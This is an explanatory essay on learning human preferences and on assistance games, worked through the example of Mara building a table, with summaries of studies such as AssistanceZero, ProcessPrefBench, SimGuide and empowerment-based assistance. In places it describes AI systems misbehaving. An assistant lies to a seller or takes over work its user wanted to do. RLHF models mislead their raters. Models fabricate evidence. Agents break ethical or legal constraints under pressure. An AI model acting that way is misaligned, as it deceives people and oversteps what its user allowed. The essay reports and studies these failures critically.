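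Sometimes a learned reward does have the right form. Suppose people choose by cumulative advantage, but the learner assumes partial return. It will then treat the advantages as rewards, a mistake examined in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The advantage of an action is

A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s)

where E is the expected value over possible next states. This is the true reward plus a shaping bonus with V* as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. In the three-state example, moving on from the instrumental state has an advantage of 0. Staying there for a step has an advantage of −1 − 0.70 = −1.70, because the agent pays a cost of 1 and forgoes the average reward of 0.70. It therefore moves on.

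This requires people to have correct beliefs about the environment, as Marklund and Van Roy show. It can also fail if the learner only approximates the advantages. Marklund and colleagues describe experiments by Knox and others in which agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly in several tasks. One likely reason is that the best action always has an advantage of 0, so a small positive error can make repeating a loop look better than finishing the task.

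### What behaviour alone can't settle

All these methods assume something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner, p, includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows her policy, π, perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The learner has to work out p and her reward function, R, from π.

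Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for every R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. Several very different descriptions therefore fit Alice's behaviour equally well:

| Description | What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Good health and, to a lesser extent, tasty food | She usually picks what she expects to be best. |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | She would act in the same way whatever she wanted. |
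| Greedy planner | To do whatever she in fact does | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward. |
| Anti-greedy planner | To avoid doing whatever she in fact does | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. |
| Reversed | Bad health and, to a lesser extent, unpleasant food | She usually picks what she expects to be worst. |

An assistant could do great harm by acting on the wrong description. If it accepted the reversed one, it would try to ruin her health. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that for any policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

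When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy descriptions add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are among the simplest. The reversed description is about as simple as the plausible one, because it only changes the signs.

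A realistic description probably has to be more complex, because it must specify the strength of each of a person's biases, including how that strength varies. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the formal results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

Bootstrapped return has the same problem. A person with the reward function −r and the value function −V who tends to choose the trajectory with the lower score would give the same answers as a person with r and V who tends to choose the one with the higher score. Marklund and Van Roy exclude this possibility by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative* because observation can't establish it.

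### Which assumptions and evidence help

Few people would object to assuming that others usually choose what they prefer, and this is enough to reject the reversed description. A harder problem is to choose between plausible descriptions. Suppose Alice's habits change, and in the evenings she now picks ice cream 82 per cent of the time. Two explanations fit:

- *She acts on what she wants.* Taking everything into account, ice cream is better for her by 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 82 per cent.
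- *She is impulsive.* Ice cream tastes better by 4 but does harm worth 5 to her health. In the evening, she gives later effects only half their proper weight, so ice cream seems better by 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

If she acts on what she wants, the assistant should keep buying ice cream. If she is impulsive, she is worse off by 1 each time she eats it, and may welcome help resisting it.

The assistant could let Alice order her evening dessert in the morning. The taste and the harm would then both be in the future, so if she is impulsive, she would give half weight to each. Ice cream would seem worse than vegetables by 0.5, and she would order vegetables 62 per cent of the time. If she instead acts on what she wants, she should still usually order ice cream. But this test assumes that her morning choices are less biased than her evening ones. If she orders vegetables only to feel virtuous, the assistant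 will draw the wrong conclusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with specific biases, such as impatience and short-sighted planning. A more common approach is to assume that people make random errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but if Alice is impulsive every evening, a learner that assumes her errors are random only becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion as it observes more evenings.

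Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a very strong hand, although her opponent's confident play suggests that he may have an even better one. She may want his money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and think, judging by his confidence, that he probably will. She makes the same call either way, but an observer who could inspect her decision procedure would see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. The observer would still need to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards, the opponent and the chance of winning, which is very hard to establish for a human brain.

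People can also state their reasons, but statements are behaviour too, so using them as evidence requires assumptions about honesty and self-knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann note that something as trivial as the order of questions can change what people say they value. Yet people often agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and that an AI system would need similar ones.

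### Rewards for liking a method

In the three-state example, each state has a fixed reward, however the agent got there. Such a reward function, r(s), can't represent a liking for a method. Suppose Mara can sand a board by hand or with a machine, and either takes her from "rough board" to "smooth board" in one step. The function gives both methods the same total reward, even though she enjoys sanding by hand.

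The designer could try to represent her enjoyment of sanding by hand by increasing the reward for a smooth board. But this would reward machine sanding just as much, and would give an agent a reason to keep smooth boards instead of making them into a table. A state-action reward r(s, a) avoids both problems by assigning +1 to sanding by hand and −1 to sanding by machine, whatever the reward for the board.

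Some preferences also depend on what happened earlier. Mara may enjoy dinner more at a table she built than at an identical one she bought. The state ("table in place") and the action ("have dinner") are the same in both cases, so r(s, a) must give both the same reward. To represent the difference, the designer can apply the reward function to the whole history or record the relevant part of the history in the state. With the second approach, dinner could be worth 12 in the state "table she built" and 10 in the state "table she bought".

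To do this, the learner has to know which differences matter to Mara. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, describes a person as keeping track of events in her own way. After each action Aₜ and observation Oₜ₊₁, she updates a mental state:

S̃ₜ₊₁ = g̃(S̃ₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁)

Her rewards depend on this mental state, which may differ from the states the learner uses. The learner must therefore discover which situations she treats as different, as well as how much she values each.

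More flexible reward functions also make it easier to mistake a means for an end. If Mara sands by hand because she believes it gives a better finish, a learner using r(s, a) may wrongly infer that she enjoys sanding by hand. If every history can have its own reward, some reward function will fit anything she does, just as any choice of seat at the garden party could be explained once every seat counted as a different outcome on every menu.

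So the designer has to decide in advance which features of a history can matter, such as who did the work and how, and then vary them one at a time. For example, the assistant could offer Mara a machine she knows will give the same finish as sanding by hand, in the same time. If she still sands by hand, and we assume she usually chooses what she prefers, she probably values the sanding for its own sake.

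## Helping a person whose goal, method and product matter separately

Suppose Mara tells an AI assistant that she needs a sturdy kitchen table. The assistant can get her one and still fail her in at least three ways:

- *It takes over the work.* She was looking forward to building the table, but the assistant orders one while she is still choosing boards.
- *It uses a method she rejects.* It gets her a discount by falsely telling the seller that another shop has offered a lower price.
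- *It delivers a product she dislikes.* The table is sturdy but too high for her chairs.

All three tables fit her request, so comparing the result with the request would not reveal any of these failures. To avoid them, the assistant needs to know whether she values the work, what she won't allow anyone to do on her behalf, and which features she forgot to mention. It will rarely know all of this when it has to act.

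### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of helping someone without fully knowing what she wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016, the second of which called it "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The game works as follows:

1. It begins in some state, with a person who has certain wants, θ. Here θ stays fixed, unlike the changing outlook it stood for earlier. The person knows θ, while the assistant knows only how probable each possible θ is.
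2. At each step, the person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant takes an action aᴿ.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), but the assistant can't see how large it is.
4. The state changes. The assistant sees the new state and what the person did, and can revise its beliefs about θ.

The assistant tries to maximise the expected total reward,

E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

Suppose it starts out thinking that there is a 40 per cent chance that Mara wants to build the table herself. She then sharpens her plane. If she would do this 60 per cent of the time when she wanted to build and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, the probability that she wants to build rises to

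0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

The assistant's success depends on what Mara really wants, so it has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, in which an assistant can also score well by misleading the people who rate it.

The general formula allows the reward to depend on actions, but a designer might simplify it to R(s; θ), which depends only on states. If the states record height, the assistant could still learn to avoid the table that is too high, by watching Mara measure her chairs and inferring which tables would suit her. But as with sanding by hand, this reward can't reflect how the result came about, so the assistant could not learn that she objects to the lie unless the states recorded the lie.

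A reward that depends only on states can give the assistant a reason to take over the work. Suppose the arrival of a table is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. Ordering takes one step and building takes five, so ordering is worth 10 and building is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6. Under this reward, the assistant should order the table no matter how much Mara wants to build it. If the reward also includes 2 points for every step in which Mara herself does woodwork, building is worth about 14.8, and the assistant should leave it to her.

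Including actions in the formula is not enough if none of the possible θs gives woodwork any value. An assistant that assigns zero probability to "Mara enjoys building" will keep it at zero whatever it sees. If she waves it away from the workbench, it will have to find another explanation, perhaps that she wants a different finish.

### An assistant that can't see the blueprint

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games only with very few possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house out of blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point and doing so incorrectly loses 1, whether the person or the assistant does it.

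A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, the assistant's blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated person and houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training:

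| | Share of house completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard method | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The researchers also tested AssistanceZero with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra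 blocks, it would break the others.

These results show that an assistant can infer a detailed product from what a person does. But the reward for a correct block is the same whoever places it, so the results don't show that the assistant can learn how much of the work she wants to do herself. Laidlaw and colleagues count it as a success when the person takes fewer actions, but someone who plays Minecraft because she likes building might see that as a loss. A striving player, who wants the struggle more than the win, might too.

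Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks would make this worse. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this reward with the standard method, and warn that it may give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from acting so that the assistant can act instead.

### Which level of wants to infer

Mara wants to plane a board to make a table, and she wants the table so that she can have friends round to dinner. An assistant could try to infer her wants at any of these levels. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the two ends of the range in a 2015 essay, "Ambitious vs. narrow value learning". In *narrow* value learning, the system learns the subgoals and instrumental values that a person is currently pursuing, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In *ambitious* value learning, it learns the person's preferences about very long-term outcomes,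 well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died. It might then choose subgoals very different from the person's own.

If Mara is planing a board, a narrow assistant sharpens the blade or holds the board steady. It doesn't need to know whether she enjoys planing, because it supports her method either way. An ambitious assistant might conclude that she really wants company, and book a restaurant. This could be better for her than any table, but only if she does want company and the assistant has considered any value she places on the woodwork itself.

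Narrow learning therefore makes the assistant less likely to take over work that Mara wanted to do herself. If it also learns what she won't do in her own dealings, it is less likely to lie to a seller for her. But it can also help her carry out a bad plan efficiently. If Mara hates woodwork and builds only because she thinks shop tables are flimsy, a narrow assistant may spend weeks holding boards for her. Christiano allows it to correct errors that she would recognise as errors, so it could at least tell her that the shop sells sturdy tables.

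An ambitious assistant's mistakes can also be worse than a narrow one's. If a narrow assistant misunderstands what Mara is doing with a board, she loses an afternoon. If an ambitious assistant mistakes a means for an end, it may pursue the wrong thing for years, and she may find it hard to notice because its actions never resembled her own plans. Christiano argued that narrow learning might be enough even for very capable systems, because people's instrumental values include understanding their situation and staying in control of it.

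### When to ask

Whichever level the assistant infers, it will sometimes have to choose between acting on a guess and asking. Suppose again that the probability that Mara values building is 0.4. Delivering a table is worth 10 if she only wants the table and −2 if she wants to build. Helping her build is worth 6 if she only wants the table and 9 if she wants to build. Asking first subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome because it interrupts her, and she answers correctly.

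| | She only wants the table (0.6) | She wants to build (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a table | 10 | −2 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 |
| Help her build | 6 | 9 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2 |
| Ask first | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6 |

Asking her is the best of the three choices, helping her build is second, and delivering a table is worst. An assistant that acted on the most likely explanation, that she only wants the table, would deliver one. Helping her build is better than delivering a table because wrongly delivering one loses 11 points, while wrongly helping her build loses only 4.

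To see when asking stops being worthwhile, let p be the probability that she values building and c the cost of asking. The expected values are then

deliver = 10 − 12p

help = 6 + 3p

ask = 10 − p − c

Asking is better than delivering when 11p > c, and better than helping when 4 − 4p > c. When c = 1, the assistant should ask if p is between about 0.09 and 0.75, deliver a table if p is lower, and help her build one if p is higher. So if it has seen her sharpen her plane and p has risen to 0.8, it should help without asking, because helping has an expected value of 8.4 and asking first has 8.2.

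At the original p of 0.4, asking is worthwhile only if its downside is less than 2.4. Asking is most valuable when p is about 0.27, where delivering and helping are equally good. It then adds 2.93 before subtracting the downside, so the assistant should never ask if the downside is larger than that.

Mara may also answer wrongly, since people can mispredict what they will enjoy. Suppose her answer is correct with probability q, whichever she wants. When p is 0.4 and asking reduces the value by 1, asking and doing as she says is worth 1.8 + 6.8q. This is more than the 7.2 from helping without asking only if q is above about 0.79. An assistant that doubts her forecast could suggest she try an afternoon in the workshop before deciding.

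This question wouldn't prevent the other two failures. Mara could truthfully say that she only wants the table, and the assistant could still buy one that is too high or lie to the seller. The assistant would have to interrupt her many times to ask about everything that might matter, but it can ask less often by remembering her answers. If one answer applies to ten pieces of furniture, the burden of asking falls from 1 to 0.1 per piece, and the question is worth asking for any p between about 0.01 and 0.97. This works only if her preference carries over from one task to the next and the assistant can apply it correctly.

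### Carrying a process preference to a new task

A *process preference* is a person's standing preference about how work is done, apart from what it yields. In *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) tested whether language models can apply such a preference to a new task. They collected three months of conversations between AI assistants and two knowledge workers. In one conversation, a user corrected a product analysis because the user wanted to know who used the product and how, rather than its market share. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a different product without restating that preference.

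Yang and Liu made 66 such pairs, each with an old conversation and a new task. Three models answered each task with no history, with the full old conversation, or with the model's own summary of the preference written as an instruction. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 2. A score of 1 meant the preference had only a local or cosmetic effect, and a score of 2 meant it changed the answer's reasoning, organisation, conclusion or delivery.

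| | Gain in preference score | Answers with fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No history | – | 5.8% |
| Full conversation | +0.204 | 10.1% |
| Summarised preference | +0.244 | 10.4% |

The history helped, but the average score with the summary was about 0.87, still below the level for a cosmetic effect. Using the full conversation instead of the summary made no reliable difference. Fabrication also increased, which is more worrying. In some cases, the history showed that the user liked specific evidence, and the model supplied details that the material for the new task didn't support. Such an answer seems to follow the user's method, but it leaves out finding the evidence, the step that made the method useful.

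The study is narrow. One of the two users is also an author, and 52 of the 66 cases come from one person. The researchers chose the relevant conversation for each task, so the models didn't have to find it. Yang and Liu checked the AI judge against human judgments on only 30 answers, and they say this check doesn't validate the difference in fabrication.

In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) covered many more preferences by simulating users. They defined 31 settings, such as how often an agent should ask for confirmation and how much of its work it should show. A language model played a user with one of these preferences but never stated it outright. Four other models acted as agents in two conditions, each with 283 test cases. In one, they received a sample of earlier interaction and were told to infer the user's preferences from it. In the other, they received only general instructions.

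With the history, the average rating for matching the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale, with gains ranging from 4 to 32 per cent across models. Ratings of the user's experience rose by 7.6 per cent on average, and the agents generally used their tools slightly more accurately. They improved most on preferences about transparency and less on preferences about strategy and initiative, which include how proactive an agent should be. An agent that takes over Mara's woodwork has made a mistake about initiative, one of the areas where the history helped less.

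The four agents also served as the judges. Li and colleagues found that each judge was unreliable alone, but that their combined ratings were fairly consistent and correlated with those of five volunteers at between 0.52 and 0.78. Real users might react differently from simulated ones. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the history from that of the instruction to use it.

### Preferences that conflict, and rules with no price

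A person may want different methods in different parts of her life. Mara might happily spend six weekends building her own table but want the quickest option when she furnishes her office. An assistant that remembers only that she likes to build things will give her the wrong advice about the office.

Shah (2026), in *SimGuide*, tested ways of giving an agent this kind of information. He wrote nine fictional users with 28 contexts between them, such as work, family and health. Each context lists priorities, *hard* constraints that a plan must never break and *soft* ones that it may trade off. The agents planned 47 tasks in which the right plan depended on which contexts applied. An AI judge scored how well each plan satisfied the user's constraints, from 0 to 1:

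| What the agent received | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.353 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Five similar past decisions | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Separate contexts, no rule for conflicts | 0.501 | 0.722 | 0.887 |
| Separate contexts and a rule for conflicts | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |

The past decisions came from the same underlying preferences, so the agents given them did worse because of the form of the information. A record of what somebody chose doesn't show which part of her life the choice belonged to, or whether she would have compromised for a better price. Shah also added examples of users applying their constraints, such as one who rejected a late flight although it was 120 dollars cheaper. These examples clearly helped only the weakest model. Claude already had perfect scores on 35 of the 47 tasks without them, so the benchmark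 provides little evidence about more capable models.

The fictional users have unusually tidy preferences, and someone still has to infer such a profile from a real person's behaviour. The AI judge is also imprecise. Its scores correlated at only 0.52 with those of a second AI judge.

Shah's hard constraints suit the principles behind Weber's value-rational action, because a person won't give up those principles for any benefit. If Mara refuses to let anyone lie for her, the assistant should rule out the lie before it compares prices.

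Telling an agent to respect a person's limits doesn't by itself stop it from choosing a method she rejects. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios, each with a performance target that the agent could reach by breaking ethical, legal or safety constraints. The rate of violations ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, and nine of the 12 models were between 30 and 50 per cent. The researchers designed the scenarios to put pressure on the models to break constraints, so the rates don't show how often agents do so in ordinary work.

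### How much of the work people want to keep

The experiments with simulated users can't show how much real people want to do themselves. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend 2,000 dollars on their own development. None had used such agents before. Each person attempted two tasks while thinking aloud, then gave an interview.

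Participants generally completed the tasks and were often impressed. Some wanted to help design every slide, while others were happy to leave the whole presentation to the agent, but the agents tended to assume that people wanted little involvement. Some participants found progress reports reassuring, and others found them overwhelming. Several wanted a way to pause or stop the agent mid-task.

The study includes examples of the other two failures. Some participants didn't want to give an agent their passwords, although its method required them. One participant asked for slides about bats and got photographs with very little text, which would have suited an expert but not that participant. Shome and colleagues identified such problems through interviews, and their sample is too small to estimate how common each one is.

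People may also find it hard to describe the method they want. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lets users demonstrate a task in a web browser and turns the demonstration into a procedure they can edit and reuse. In a 12-person study, participants preferred this to writing instructions or building the procedure by hand when the task was exploratory and its goal was hard to put into words. A demonstration shows what Mara does, but the assistant must still work out which steps she cares about and which are only habits.

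*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers rated tasks from their own jobs from 1 to 5 by how much they would want an AI system to do the whole task for them. Of the 844 tasks, 46.1 per cent had an average rating above 3. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks had an average rating above 3.

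Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and tasks where they feared losing their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are weak. Workers were asked to consider enjoyment and job security just before they gave their ratings, which may have strengthened the correlations. A worker who wants to keep a task because she needs the wage may not value doing it for its own sake.

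Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much collaboration between person and AI each task needed, and compared their answers with those of 52 AI experts. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary in 47.5 per cent of tasks, and the two groups agreed in 26.9 per cent. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership.

An assistant could use such figures to set its initial p, the probability that a person values the work. But an occupation's average is weak evidence about any one member. If 40 per cent of furniture makers want to do their own sanding, an assistant that treats them all alike will be wrong about many, so it should still ask the person or watch them work.

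### Enlarging what a person can do

An assistant might avoid the problem of inferring what people want by helping them do more of whatever they choose. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method based on *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens later. For her present action a and a later state s⁺, the measure is

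I(a; s⁺) = E[log₂ (P(s⁺ | a) / P(s⁺))]

This is the *mutual information* between the two, which is how much you learn about the later state by finding out what she did. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Suppose Mara is equally likely to try the workshop door or stay in the kitchen. If the door is locked, she ends up in the kitchen either way, and the mutual information is 0. If the assistant unlocks it, her action determines where she ends up, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The assistant maximises a discounted sum of such terms, so it also has a reason to prepare for choices she will face later, and it can do all this without knowing whether she wants to build a table.

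Myers and colleagues report that their method did better than earlier ones of this kind in a simulated world with obstacles and also worked in the cooking game Overcooked. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, increasing this measure raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that she chooses better actions more often, that every state is reachable, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

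The assumption about goals is unrealistic, because people care a lot about some outcomes and not at all about others. If Mara has no preference among eight varnishes and picks at random, her choice adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the measure. If she always builds when she could buy, that choice adds nothing when the assistant calculates the measure from her behaviour, because her action never varies. So the assistant could gain more by offering her varnishes she doesn't care about than by protecting the choice that matters most to her.

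The measure also doesn't distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable ways of giving Mara options. Lying to the seller would leave her with more money and therefore more options. And some people don't want the assistant to remove obstacles. A climber who has chosen a difficult route, for example, would not want it to install a ladder.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extended the approach by training a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a comparison assistant 78 per cent of the time. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) found another problem in simulations with several people, which is that an assistant that increases one person's influence can reduce another's. If Mara shares her workshop with a neighbour, an assistant that reserves every tool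 for Mara increases her options but reduces the neighbour's.

The approach may be most useful when people can't say reliably what they want. Suppose the assistant puts oak boards and a furniture catalogue in front of Mara and leaves the rest to her. If she then chooses correctly but loses 2 points by having less help, this is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6. That is better than the 7.2 from helping her build without asking, but worse than the 8.6 from asking when she answers correctly. If her answers are right less than about 85 per cent of the time, leaving her the boards and the catalogue is better than asking.
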